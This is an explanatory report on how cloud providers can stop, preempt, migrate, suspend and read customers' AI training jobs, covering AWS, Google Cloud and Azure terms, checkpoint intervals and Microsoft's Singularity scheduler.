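# What cloud providers can do to customers' AI workloads: preemption, migration, suspension and access to data

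## How a cloud provider runs a customer's AI job

A cloud provider owns data centres full of servers and rents computing power over a network to customers, who run their own software there for as long as they need. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Few companies want to buy and house these chips for a job that lasts a few weeks, so many companies that build AI rent from cloud providers.

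The customer decides what to run, but the provider controls the hardware and the software that manages it. This software, called the control plane, creates, places, moves, stops and deletes customers' machines, and checks who may give these commands. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes it from the data plane, which does the work the customer pays for. For example, launching a machine is a control-plane action, but the running machine is part of the data plane. The provider can use the control plane to stop a customer's AI job or move it to other hardware. In some designs, the provider can also read the customer's data. How easily it can do each depends on the layer at which it acts.

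Suppose a company trains a model on 64 rented GPUs for two weeks, or about 21,500 GPU-hours, and saves its progress in the provider's storage. On AWS, it could use Capacity Blocks, a booking system for GPU machines. The largest block in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) has 64 machines and 512 GPUs, or eight GPUs per machine, so the company needs eight machines. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, it can book up to eight weeks ahead, for one to 14 days or for whole weeks up to 182 days, and the price is fixed at booking. The company cannot cancel the booking, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*.

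### Hosts and the scheduler

When the reservation begins, the company asks for its eight machines. The control plane then has to find hosts (physical servers) with free capacity, allocate network connections, prepare disks, generate credentials and add firewall rules. The company usually gets virtual machines, each a share of a host that behaves like a computer of its own. The hypervisor, software on the host, divides it into virtual machines and keeps them apart. In the design described in AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the control plane sends its launch and terminate commands to a controller card inside the host. The hypervisor takes start and stop commands from that card, divides up the memory and assigns the GPUs.

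A stop command travels the same route, and it can destroy a training run's recent work. While the job runs, the current version of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) is in GPU memory, and it is lost when the machine stops. The hypervisor sets the machine's main memory to zero before another customer gets it, according to AWS's *Infrastructure security in Amazon EC2*. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* explains that a stop also resets the machine's local disks and destroys their encryption keys. The company therefore depends on checkpoints, saved copies of the job's state from which it can resume, and has to keep them outside the machine. Even if the provider stops only one of the eight machines, the other 56 GPUs have to wait, because in ordinary large-scale training the GPUs exchange results at every step. If the company saves a checkpoint every hour, it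 loses up to 64 GPU-hours of work in an unannounced stop, plus the time it takes to restart.

The scheduler is the part of the control plane that decides which job gets which hosts, and for how long. A Capacity Block ends at 11:30 UTC on its last day. At 10:50 AWS sends an automatic notice so that "you can checkpoint your workload", and at 11:00 it begins terminating the machines whether or not the training has finished. Until then the company has what AWS advertises as uninterrupted access. Cheaper capacity often comes without that assurance, and the scheduler may preempt jobs running on it, which means the provider stops them to use their machines for something else.

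Hardware maintenance can interrupt a job even when the provider doesn't preempt it. AWS's *Scheduled events for Amazon EC2 instances* lists the events that AWS can impose on a rented machine, including stops, reboots and retirement. AWS emails the customer in advance, and the customer can reschedule some of these events but not all. A reboot may keep the machine on the same host or restart it on a new one, which moves the job but also interrupts it. Some providers can also use live migration, which moves a running virtual machine or job to other hardware without restarting it.

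Two outages show how separate a running job is from the software that manages it. In May 2025, a faulty configuration change overloaded Google Cloud's control plane for almost nine hours. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), the typical time to create, modify or delete a machine in two US regions rose from seconds to minutes, and the slowest operations took hours. Machines that were already running were unaffected. A company in the middle of a training run might have noticed nothing, while one whose reservation began that evening could have waited hours for the GPUs it had booked. Some machines that the scheduler had preempted got stuck while shutting down, so a provider also needs a working control plane to stop a job. In October 2025, AWS had a comparable failure in its Northern Virginia region, where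 launches of new machines failed for about eight hours.

### Storage, keys and credentials

The company writes its checkpoints to a network disk or a storage service. The provider can detach the disk, block writes or delete the stored data. Deleting old checkpoints doesn't affect a run in progress, but the next time the run is interrupted, it has to restart from the beginning.

A job that uses encrypted disks also needs a key service. On AWS, each encrypted disk has its own data key, which is protected by a main key kept in the key service. AWS manages the main key by default. The customer can instead choose a customer-managed key, whose use it controls but which usually still sits in the provider's key service. To attach the disk to a machine, AWS has the key service decrypt the data key, then holds the decrypted key in the host's hardware while the disk stays attached.

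If the main key becomes unusable halfway through the two weeks, the job keeps running at first. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives an example in which the machine continues to read and write because it uses the data key it already has. The failure comes the next time the disk has to be attached, for instance after a maintenance stop. AWS is describing customers who disable or delete their own keys, but a provider could cause the same failure by refusing to decrypt the data key. Its key service therefore gives it a delayed way to stop a job.

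The identity system decides whether a person or program may give a command. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes two checks on a command to attach an encrypted disk. AWS verifies that the customer's identity may attach the disk, and the key service decrypts the data key only if the same identity may use the main key. If the provider withdrew the company's credentials, the eight machines could go on calculating, but the company could no longer manage them, and the job would fail when it next tried to save a checkpoint to a storage service that checks credentials. A fault in a shared check can disrupt many products at once. In June 2025, requests failed across Google Cloud products because of faulty code in a system that checks requests against quotas and other policies, according to a Google report quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

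### Billing and account status

All of these layers depend on an account in good standing. Suspension means the provider disables an account, project or subscription, so that its resources stop or become unreachable. When Google Cloud suspends a project (its unit for grouping a customer's resources), it shuts down the workloads, locks users out and emails the owner instructions for appealing. Suspending a billing account affects every resource attached to it. Grounds for suspension include breaches of the terms of service, missed payments and suspected fraud.

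One command at this level takes away the example company's eight machines, its checkpoints and the means of managing them. When Google Cloud mistakenly suspended the hosting company Railway in May 2026, everything stopped at once. Getting the account back does not always restore the job. Google Cloud warns that some resources may be permanently lost and that virtual machines with local solid-state disks cannot be restarted.

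Stored data usually outlasts the machines for a while. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, a disabled subscription loses its virtual machines but its storage stays readable, so the company could still copy its checkpoints. Permanent deletion follows after one to 90 days, depending on the type of subscription. AWS closes a suspended account unless the customer gets it reinstated within 30 days. Sixty days after closing the account, AWS makes the closure permanent and deletes the contents. Google Cloud marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months. Most of these periods are long compared with a two-week training run, and each day of suspension uses up 1,536 GPU-hours of a reservation that the company cannot cancel.

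### Stopping, moving and reading

None of the commands described so far lets anyone at the provider see what the model contains. Stopping a job, moving it and reading it are separate powers, and a provider can have one without the others.

A cloud provider can stop a customer's job without seeing its data, because the control plane needs only the machine's identifier to terminate it. AWS designed its Nitro System around this difference between stopping a machine and reading its contents. Staff cannot log in to Nitro hosts, and AWS says that its operators (the people who administer its systems) cannot read a customer's memory or encrypted disks there, though they can still use a limited set of administrative commands for maintenance.

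To move a job, the provider can stop the machine and start it on another host. It then has to reconnect the disk, which can stay encrypted throughout. In a live migration, which moves the machine while it is running, the provider's software also has to copy the contents of memory, including the model's current state, although no person has to see them.

To read the weights, someone needs either a stored checkpoint and the use of its key, or access to data in use, which is held unencrypted in processor or GPU memory while the job runs. Disk encryption does not protect data in use. In confidential computing, hardware encrypts the memory against the host and, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, decrypts data only when a computation requires it, which protects the data even if the host's own software is compromised. The Confidential Computing Consortium's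 *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) also includes in its definition that the hardware must be able to give evidence of its state. It leaves attacks on availability out of scope, so a host that cannot read a job may still stop it.

Conversely, an engineer with permission to inspect one storage system may not have permission to terminate machines. Microsoft limits approved access to the operations the engineer has to perform, and the access expires. A company notices within minutes that its training has stopped, but it may not notice that someone has copied a checkpoint, because copying leaves the run unchanged.

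### Virtual machines and managed services

So far the company has rented bare virtual machines. It installs and runs its own training code, and the provider supplies the machines, disks and network. With a managed AI service, the company instead tells the provider which code to run, on how many GPUs and with what data. The provider's software starts the machines, runs the code and collects the output. If the company later offers its finished model to users through such a service, the provider's software also loads the weights and passes users' requests to the model.

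By default, Google Cloud runs managed training jobs without any connection to the customer's private network. If the customer asks for a connection, Google Cloud runs the job in a network that Google manages and links that network to the customer's own. In both cases, the training takes place on infrastructure that Google manages.

This does not mean that Google's employees can read the data, but more of the provider's software has to handle the data in readable form, and an assurance about virtual machines does not automatically carry over. AWS lists several services in which, it says, its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data, including its virtual machines and its key management service. The list is not exhaustive, and it includes no managed AI service. For systems that its operators may need to access, AWS relies on limited permissions, logging and approval by more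 than one person. Microsoft says that how much an authorised engineer can reach depends on the service and on how the customer has built and configured the workload.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Providers restrain their own powers in four ways. A technical restriction makes an action impossible by design, as with the AWS hosts that staff cannot log in to. An approval requirement blocks the action until someone consents to it. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, for example, the customer must approve certain requests by Microsoft engineers to see customer data, if the service supports the feature and the customer has turned it on. An access log records the action but doesn't prevent it. Microsoft, for example, gives some customers transparency logs that show when its engineers have used temporary access to the customers' resources. A contract promise forbids the action but doesn't technically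 prevent it.

How useful each of these safeguards is depends partly on whether the provider can still act with it in place, whether the provider can change it on its own, and whether the customer would know.

In its standard customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to use a customer's content except to provide its services or comply with the law, and not to move it out of the regions the customer has chosen unless the law or a binding order requires it. These promises don't remove any commands from the control plane, so AWS could still use or move the content. AWS could also change the promises unilaterally, because a revised agreement takes effect as soon as AWS posts it, and customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the services. The current terms already let AWS stop a customer's jobs. It may suspend the customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines, for example,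 that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose AWS to liability, and it may end the agreement immediately to comply with a government's request.

AWS has to notify the customer when it suspends an account or ends the agreement. It also promises to tell the customer about any legal demand for the customer's content, unless doing so would break the law or a binding order.

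## Google Cloud's Spot capacity and maintenance stops for GPU machines

Google Cloud regularly interrupts AI jobs for reasons unrelated to the customer's actions. It stops GPU machines to maintain their hosts, and it reclaims Spot machines, which it rents at a discount on the condition that it can take them back. How much work the customer loses depends largely on whether the warning is long enough to save a last checkpoint.

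### How live migration works

Most virtual machines on Google Cloud keep running through maintenance. When a host needs a repair or a security patch, Google moves the machines on it to another host in the same zone (a group of data centre facilities within a region). According to Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events*, the management software selects a machine, notifies it, chooses a new host and sets up an empty virtual machine there. It then opens an authenticated connection between the two hosts and starts copying the original machine to the new one.

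The machine keeps running on the old host while the software copies its memory to the new one. Some pages (small blocks of memory) change after they have been copied, so the software tracks these and sends them again. Each round usually leaves fewer changed pages than the last. When further rounds would gain little, the software pauses the machine, sends the remaining changes and starts the machine on the new host. The pause typically lasts much less than a second. The old host then briefly forwards network traffic that still arrives there, before the software deletes the old copy.

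*Seamless Transitions* (Attar-Khorasani, Sherpa and colleagues, 2025), a review of migration techniques, calls this method pre-copy. Its weakness is that the rounds of copying never converge if the machine changes its memory faster than the network can carry the changes. The alternative, post-copy, starts the machine on the new host and then fetches its memory. Post-copy sends each memory page only once, but a failure halfway through can destroy the data, and almost no working system uses this method.

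A customer can easily miss a live migration. In *Lessons learned from a year of using live migration in production*, Van Woudenberg (2016) reported that Google had carried out millions of migrations in about a year and that the vast majority of customers had not noticed its maintenance. Google therefore decided to drop the 60-second warning for machines that were not checking for it. It still records each migration in the customer's logs.

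### Why GPU machines stop instead

Google does not live-migrate machines with attached GPUs and gives no reason for this rule. It does explain why it doesn't live-migrate its H4D machines, which have a network that lets them exchange data directly between their memories. Google says live migration would severely slow the applications on these machines, and that restarting from a checkpoint works better. The same probably holds for large training runs, in which one slow machine holds up all the others. The software would also have to copy the weights in GPU memory, which change at every step. These obstacles can be overcome, since Microsoft has built a scheduler, Singularity, that moves running GPU jobs without a restart.

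Google Cloud says in its general guidance for GPU machines that maintenance typically happens once every two weeks and occasionally more often. The machine receives one hour's notice, or more for some series such as A3. After that, Google Cloud sends a shutdown signal, waits 60 seconds and forces the machine off. It can restart the machine automatically on the same host or another one in the zone. Network disks keep their data, but according to the general guidance, anything on the machine's local disks is unrecoverable.

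The figures are much better for the A3, A4 and A4X series, which Google offers for large AI jobs. Google Cloud's *Manage host events across compute instances* says that planned maintenance on most of these machines is at least 90 days apart, with 90 days' notice, and that data on local disks survives. Yet for A3 Ultra, A4 and A4X machines, Google's description of live migration mentions only ten minutes' notice. The 90 days may refer to when the maintenance date appears in the schedule, and the ten minutes to a final warning before the stop. A customer can reasonably plan around the 90 days, although Google calls that interval approximate. Keeping the only checkpoint on a local disk would be unwise, because Google does not guarantee that local data will survive.

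The company from the earlier example, which runs eight machines for two weeks, should expect about eight stops if each machine stops once every two weeks, or about one if each stops once every 90 days. If the stops come at different times, each one halts the whole job. On the A3 and newer series, the company can start pending maintenance early and on several machines at once, combining the eight stops into one break. It cannot refuse the maintenance, because Google starts it automatically when the notice period ends.

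Customers get less notice of faults. For emergency maintenance on these series, Google gives a few hours' notice, or seven days if the customer has turned on emergency notifications. Customers get no notice of a host crash, and a GPU machine can then take up to an hour to shut down. Google attaches a reason code to each maintenance event on these series, so the customer can find out the cause, such as a planned update or an overheating GPU.

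### What a Spot customer gives up

Spot machines are virtual machines that a provider rents out from spare capacity at a steep discount and can take back. Google's discount is as high as 91% for many machine types and GPUs. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* says that Google may stop or delete the machine at any time, does not cover it with an uptime guarantee and does not restart it automatically after host maintenance. The customer can try to start another one, but this works only if capacity is available.

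Google preempts Spot machines when it needs the resources "for other tasks" and for what it calls system events. By default, it also preempts Spot machines with GPUs during host maintenance. Google says the probability of preemption is generally low but varies by day and by zone. Customers can look up past preemption rates, but they cannot see why Google preempted a particular machine, including whether the capacity went to a customer paying full price or to one of Google's own projects.

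Google begins a preemption by changing a value in the machine's metadata, which the customer's software can watch. By default, the shutdown signal follows with no set delay, and the machine then has up to 30 seconds before Google forces it off, though Google does not guarantee those 30 seconds. When creating the machine, the customer can instead request 120 seconds between the metadata change and the shutdown signal, which gives the job at most two and a half minutes in total. Google still labels this option a preview.

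Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives customers two minutes' warning before it interrupts a Spot machine. According to AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, it sends the warning on a best-effort basis and recommends that customers check for it every five seconds. AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions* explains that AWS mainly interrupts machines when it needs the capacity back, sometimes for host maintenance or to retire hardware. AWS also interrupts a machine when the Spot price rises above the customer's maximum, so customers who set a maximum lose their machines more often. However, its service terms allow it to stop a Spot machine "at any time and without any notice" once the price reaches that maximum.

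The warning is shorter still on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure evicts Spot machines when it needs the capacity for customers paying the standard rate, or when the price exceeds the customer's maximum. Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* promises up to 30 seconds' notice, on a best-effort basis and only to customers who have opted in. A separate Microsoft guide gives 30 seconds as the minimum, but a careful customer would plan for less notice or none.

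Microsoft does publish hourly eviction rates. In its example, a rate of 10% means a machine has a one-in-ten chance of eviction in the next hour. The risk to a job grows with the number of machines it uses. If evictions were independent, a job on eight such machines would have a 57% chance of losing at least one within the hour.

### On-demand, reserved and fixed-term capacity

A customer who needs more certainty can pay the standard price for on-demand machines, which it can start and stop when it likes. Google does not reclaim these as it does Spot machines, but it still stops those with GPUs for maintenance. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* sets a monthly uptime target of 99.9% for most single machines, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The agreement leaves Google free to interrupt machines. If Google misses the target, the customer's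 only remedy is a credit against future bills, which it must request within 60 days. For a one-hour outage, the credit would be 10% of the monthly bill for that machine.

AWS's terms give it more freedom, because customers agree that their machines "may be terminated or replaced due to failure, retirement or other AWS requirements". AWS does not define "other AWS requirements", and the clause applies to every machine rented through its main computing service, including on-demand and reserved ones.

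On-demand customers also have no claim on capacity they are not yet using. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (November 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AWS was holding back some capacity for on-demand use. Practitioners nevertheless reported trouble getting even ordinary machines. A company that shuts down its eight machines for a day may therefore not get them back.

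Google does not preempt reserved GPU machines to free capacity. According to Google Cloud's *Choose a consumption option*, a customer can reserve any number of these machines for any length of time through its account team, and has exclusive use of them for that period. Reserved machines can still stop for maintenance, because Google sets its maintenance rules by machine series. When the reservation ends, Google deletes it and stops or deletes the machines, as the customer has chosen.

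Under AWS's terms, Reserved Instances are mainly a pricing arrangement, despite the name. The customer cannot cancel and must pay for the full term. AWS can end the programme at any time, as long as it refunds the unused share of any upfront fee.

Fixed-term capacity suits a two-week run better than a long reservation does. Google's calendar mode lets customers book up to 80 machines for up to 90 days. Google also sells a cheaper option, Flex-start, whose machines start when capacity becomes available and then run for up to seven days without preemption. The example company would have to split its run into two Flex-start periods, with a wait of unknown length between them.

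The closest AWS product is the Capacity Block from the earlier example. The contract lets AWS shut the machines down in the last 30 minutes without its usual warning. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, AWS published new terms in July 2026 that lengthened this window to 60 minutes for UltraServers, a separate type of Capacity Block. The new terms also let AWS terminate machines on other capacity reservations if it suspects that the customer has resold them.

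### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in an interruption, but each one takes time away from training. The best interval follows from adding up the two costs. Suppose a checkpoint takes C minutes, interruptions come every M minutes on average, and the job saves a checkpoint every T minutes. Writing checkpoints then uses a fraction C/T of the time. An interruption strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys T/2 minutes of work, which is a fraction T/(2M) of the time. The total, C/T + T/(2M), is smallest when its two parts are equal, and this happens at

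T = √(2 × C × M).

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule. If a checkpoint takes five minutes and interruptions come every 24 hours (1,440 minutes), the interval is √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes. The job spends 5/120 of its time, or 4.2%, on checkpoints and loses another 4.2% to interruptions. The total, about 8%, is roughly 1,800 of the example company's 21,500 GPU-hours.

The 24 hours are the average time between interruptions to the whole job. With eight machines that fail independently, each would have to run for eight days on average between interruptions. If the job instead lost a machine every four hours, the company should save a checkpoint every 49 minutes, and the job would lose about 20% of its time.

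Spot can still be worth using, because at the full 91% discount, a job that wastes 8% of its time costs about a tenth of the standard price. But the formula leaves out the time needed to restart and to find a replacement machine. When GPUs are scarce, that wait may be longer than the wasted time the formula counts.

If every interruption came with more than five minutes' notice, the company could save one checkpoint just before each stop and skip the regular ones. It would lose five minutes a day, or 0.35%. It would still need some regular checkpoints, because hosts also crash without warning. The table shows which notice periods leave time for a five-minute checkpoint.

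| Interruption | Notice | Time for a last checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Spot, default | Up to 30 seconds | No |
| Google Cloud Spot, 120-second option | Up to 150 seconds | No |
| AWS Spot | 2 minutes | No |
| Microsoft Azure Spot | About 30 seconds | No |
| Google maintenance, most GPU machines | 60 minutes | Yes |
| Google maintenance, final warning on A3 Ultra, A4 and A4X | 10 minutes | Yes, if the save starts within 5 minutes |
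| Google emergency maintenance, A3 and newer | A few hours | Yes |
| End of an AWS Capacity Block | 10 minutes | Yes, if the save starts within 5 minutes |
| Host crash | None | No |

None of the Spot notices is long enough for a five-minute save, so a Spot customer whose checkpoints take that long has to rely on its regular checkpoints. If the customer could cut the save to one minute, the AWS notice and Google's 120-second option would both be long enough. Its software would still have to react quickly, because the warning appears on the machine that is about to stop, and the job has to pass it on to the other seven machines before they can all save a consistent state.

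### Who gets the GPUs when they are scarce

There is good evidence that some providers put their own AI work first when they allocate new capacity. In January 2026 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company first meets demand for GPUs from its own Copilot products, then from its research and development, and gives the remainder to Azure customers. She added that Azure's growth rate, 39% that quarter, would have been above 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

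Google has a similar policy. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that frontier research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, gets priority for computing capacity. According to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), this can limit Google Cloud's near-term sales.

Amazon appears to have done the opposite, at least for ordinary processors. An article by 董 in *Agentic AI新趋势*, based on reporting by the technology publication The Information, says that AWS managers told engineers in May 2026 to save computing resources so that customers would have enough. Engineers shut down idle machines, and one said waits for new processor capacity had grown from hours to days. A consultant to AWS customers had seen no shortage of processor capacity promised under contract, but Spot machines had become harder to get in bulk.

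The evidence on whether size protects customers is mixed. Hood said that Microsoft's GPU contracts with some of its largest customers cover the chips' entire useful life, which makes those chips unavailable to everyone else. AWS has likewise sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027. In both cases, the big customers bought their priority openly and in advance. But in June 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not meet the demand.

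All of these cases concern the allocation of new capacity or access to a model. None shows a provider stopping a customer's running job to give the GPUs to its own researchers or to a favoured customer, so that remains conjecture. The Spot terms would allow it, since neither Google's "other tasks" nor the "AWS capacity requirements" in Amazon's contract excludes the provider's own work. A Google customer who suspected it could not check, because Google does not disclose the reason for a preemption.

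## Microsoft's Singularity scheduler: moving running AI jobs between data centres

Singularity, Microsoft's scheduler for AI jobs, can preempt a training job, save its complete state and resume it in another data centre from the same instruction. It can also change how many GPUs a running job uses. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) was the first full account of a scheduler that can do this to every job without the user's cooperation. Google, by contrast, stops its GPU machines for maintenance and leaves customers to restart from their own checkpoints.

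Microsoft built Singularity to keep expensive hardware busy. The scheduler treats all of the company's GPUs and other AI chips, wherever they are, as one shared cluster. When use of a finished model rises, Singularity can reassign GPUs from training jobs to running that model. It can also move small jobs to free neighbouring machines for a large job that needs them, and move jobs off machines before an upgrade.

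None of this would work reliably if it depended on users to write code for saving and resuming their jobs. According to Shukla and colleagues, most training programs at the time had no such code. Many earlier schedulers assumed that they did. The earlier system Gandiva did not need it, but only because it made extensive changes to the software framework that the training programs used.

### How the device proxy captures a job

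A training program runs partly on an ordinary processor and partly on GPUs. CRIU, a Linux tool, can freeze a program, save its memory and restart it on another machine. However, it can't handle programs that use a GPU, because the GPU's software leaves entries in the program's memory that are tied to that device.

Singularity solves this with a device proxy, a separate program that operates the GPU for the job. When the job starts, Singularity loads a library into the customer's program. The library intercepts every call to the GPU, such as a request for memory or a command to start a calculation, and passes it to the proxy, which carries it out. This keeps anything tied to the device out of the customer's program, so CRIU can save it.

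To save a job, CRIU copies the program's memory and its exact position in the code. The proxy copies the contents of GPU memory, mainly the model's weights and the optimizer state (running statistics that the training method keeps for each weight). The proxy also controls how the job uses GPU memory, so it can skip empty regions. Singularity also saves any local files the job has opened for writing.

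Many GPUs hold identical copies of the weights, so Singularity computes a checksum (a short code derived from the contents) for each block of GPU data before uploading it, and skips the block if another GPU has already uploaded the same one. For an internal Microsoft language model with 8 billion parameters, running on 32 GPUs, the saved state was 162 GB of GPU data and 13 GB of program memory, compared with 274 GB for a checkpoint made by the job's own code.

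At the new site, CRIU restarts the program and the library starts a fresh proxy. The proxy repeats the earlier calls that set up the GPU, then copies the data back to the same memory addresses, because the customer's program still refers to them. For other GPU objects, the proxy gives the program a stand-in identifier from the beginning and links it to the new object after the move. The parts of the job then reconnect over the network and training continues.

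### Stopping every worker at the same point

A large job consists of many workers, usually one per GPU. In the simplest arrangement, each worker holds a full copy of the model and processes different training examples. The workers then combine their results in an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers from every worker and gives each worker the sum. An all-reduce can finish only if every worker takes part. If the scheduler froze one worker after its hundredth all-reduce when another had already begun the hundred-and-first, the second worker would wait forever.

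Singularity therefore needs a barrier, a point at which all workers stop together. It creates one by adding a tiny all-reduce before each of the job's own. In this extra exchange, each worker sends two integers:

- **need_barrier** is 1 if the scheduler's command to stop has reached this worker, and 0 otherwise.
- **ack_barrier** is 1 if this worker has entered phase 2, the stopping phase, and 0 otherwise.

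Phase 1 is normal training, in which workers send the two integers but don't wait for the sums. A worker enters phase 2 when it receives the command, or when it reads a need_barrier sum above zero. From then on, it finishes each communication before starting another. The job can safely stop when the ack_barrier sum equals the number of workers.

Suppose a job has four workers, A to D, and the command reaches B just before the second exchange. Each cell shows need_barrier first and ack_barrier second.

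| Exchange | A | B | C | D | Sums | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Training continues |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | A and C read the sums and enter phase 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | D reads the sums late and enters phase 2 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 4 | All four stop |

All workers receive the same sums, so they all stop after the fourth exchange with no communication unfinished. Shukla and colleagues guarantee that the barrier takes at most two mini-batches, the sets of examples that the job processes between updates of the weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model, one mini-batch took about seven seconds, so the scheduler would wait at most about 14 seconds.

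Some models are too large for one GPU, so the job splits them across several GPUs that constantly pass intermediate results to one another. For these jobs, Singularity runs the extra exchange only at the end of each mini-batch, when none of these results are in transit. This delays the stop by a few seconds but leaves less data to save.

### Overhead and pause times

Shukla and colleagues tested seven models, with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters, on servers with eight GPUs each. The device proxy slowed training by less than 3%, and a few jobs ran slightly faster with it.

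Moving a job to new machines took between 28 and 141 seconds, and about a minute or less for most of the models. The slowest job was the 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, which spent 98 of its 141 seconds uploading its state to Azure's storage service and downloading it again. The experiments include no separate times for moves between regions, which could take longer.

If the example company's 64 GPUs stood idle for 141 seconds, it would lose about 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with up to 64 GPU-hours in an unannounced stop with hourly checkpoints. The pause would be longer if the company's model were much larger than the ones Microsoft tested, as it might be.

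Singularity can also shrink a job, for example from 32 GPUs to 16. It moves half of the workers onto the GPUs that the other half are using, and the two workers on each GPU take turns. Swapping a worker's entire memory in and out at every turn would make training several times slower. But workers with copies of the same part of the model have identical weights after each update, so the proxy can keep one copy of the weights for both and perform the update once. A job takes twice as long on half the GPUs, and for most models the sharing added less than 3% to that time.

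The customer's program still has 32 workers after losing half its GPUs, and the only difference visible from inside the job is slower training.

### Guaranteeing speed instead of machines

Because Singularity can pause a job without losing work, Microsoft could promise customers a certain speed instead of particular machines. Shukla and colleagues measure this speed as the GPU time fraction, which is the time a job would take on dedicated GPUs divided by the time it actually takes. A job may therefore take at most its time on dedicated GPUs divided by the guaranteed fraction. They call the percentages below illustrative.

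| Tier | Guaranteed fraction | Longest time for a 100-hour job | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 95% | 100 / 0.95 = 105 hours | Almost never |
| Standard | 70% | 100 / 0.70 = 143 hours | Infrequent |
| Basic | None | No limit | Frequent |

The example company's two-week run could take up to 14.7 days at the Premium tier and 20 days at the Standard tier. It would pay only for the GPU time it used.

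The 95% guarantee applies to each hour, which leaves three minutes an hour for interrupting a Premium job. The 8-billion-parameter model could move once in that time, but it could not shrink to half its GPUs, which alone took 228 seconds. For the largest jobs, the guarantee would considerably limit what the scheduler could do, as long as Microsoft kept to it. Shukla and colleagues say only that the scheduler tries to minimise violations.

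### What the saved copy contains

A provider that moves a job this way also handles a full copy of it. The saved state includes the weights, the optimizer state, the program's memory and the local files the job has changed. The program's memory probably contains some training data and any passwords or keys the program is using.

Microsoft would hold such copies even if it never moved the job, because Singularity also saves each job at an interval the user chooses, such as every 30 minutes, in case the hardware fails. Singularity puts its copy in storage, where it can remain after the job has moved, whereas Google's live migration copies memory directly between hosts. Shukla and colleagues don't say how long Microsoft keeps these copies, whether it encrypts them or which operators can access them.

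Singularity can move a job without anyone at Microsoft reading the copies it makes. Customers who keep ordinary checkpoints in a provider's storage have also put their weights there, but they can first encrypt those checkpoints on their own machines with a key the storage service never receives. That doesn't protect the weights from being copied in readable form by Singularity, which copies the job's live memory, where the weights have to be readable for training to continue. The same memory may well contain the customer's encryption key.

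Microsoft could encrypt the saved state before storing it, which would protect it from an operator who could reach the storage but not the key. The scheduler's software would still handle unencrypted data when saving and restoring the job. A customer who controlled the key could refuse to let Microsoft decrypt the saved state, but then the job couldn't resume.

Confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a job's memory so that the host can't read it, could offer more protection. Singularity's method would fail if the checkpointing software ran on the host, because the software couldn't read the weights. Checkpointing software inside the protected virtual machine could encrypt the saved state and release the key only to a new machine shown to have equal protection. Microsoft would then move a copy that its operators couldn't read. The customer would still have to trust the checkpointing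 software, but the hardware could provide evidence of which version was running.

Azure offers confidential virtual machines with GPUs, according to Bisson (2024) in *Inside today's Azure AI cloud data centers*. He also describes Microsoft's scheduler but doesn't say whether it can move these machines. The conclusion that whoever runs the scheduler can obtain a usable copy of the model still holds for Singularity's published design.

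Customers may also not know where that copy is. Singularity can move jobs between regions, and Shukla and colleagues present it as an advantage that users needn't be aware of the mechanism. They describe no setting that would keep a job in one region. A provider could add one, but the provider would control it. An attentive customer might notice a gap of a minute or two in the job's logs, but the gap wouldn't show where the job had gone.

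### Project Forge and outside customers

By May 2023 Microsoft had changed Singularity's name to Project Forge. ITPro Today's *Microsoft CTO Details Azure Cloud Innovation and Future at Build 2023* (2023) reported a talk by Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, who co-wrote the Singularity paper. He said that Project Forge pooled AI hardware from all of Microsoft's regions to keep GPUs "as close to 100% utilization" as possible. Users received a virtual cluster, and their jobs ran wherever there was free capacity.

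That month, Microsoft's video series Microsoft Mechanics (2023) demonstrated how Project Forge restores a long training job that fails or has to move. NVIDIA's post about the demonstration, *New Video*, describes the checkpointing as transparent, as it was in the 2022 design.

The scheduler may have become more flexible since the 2022 version, which worked only with NVIDIA GPUs. According to Bisson, a high-priority job can evict a low-priority one, which the scheduler moves to another region or to a different class of AI chip.

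None of these accounts makes clear whether Project Forge runs jobs for outside customers. Bisson writes that it treats all the available AI chips in Azure as one pool, which suggests that it does. But Shukla and colleagues describe Singularity as a service for AI workloads "at Microsoft", and they thank its customers without saying whether any were outside the company.

Customers who rent bare virtual machines don't appear to get this service. Azure evicts Spot machines and leaves customers to recover their own work. Microsoft would have little reason to evict these machines if Project Forge could move them without losing anything.

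The device proxy also needs a library inside the customer's program. A managed AI service can add the library when it starts the customer's code, but on a bare virtual machine the customer decides what to install. Any outside customers' jobs that run on Project Forge therefore probably do so through managed services.

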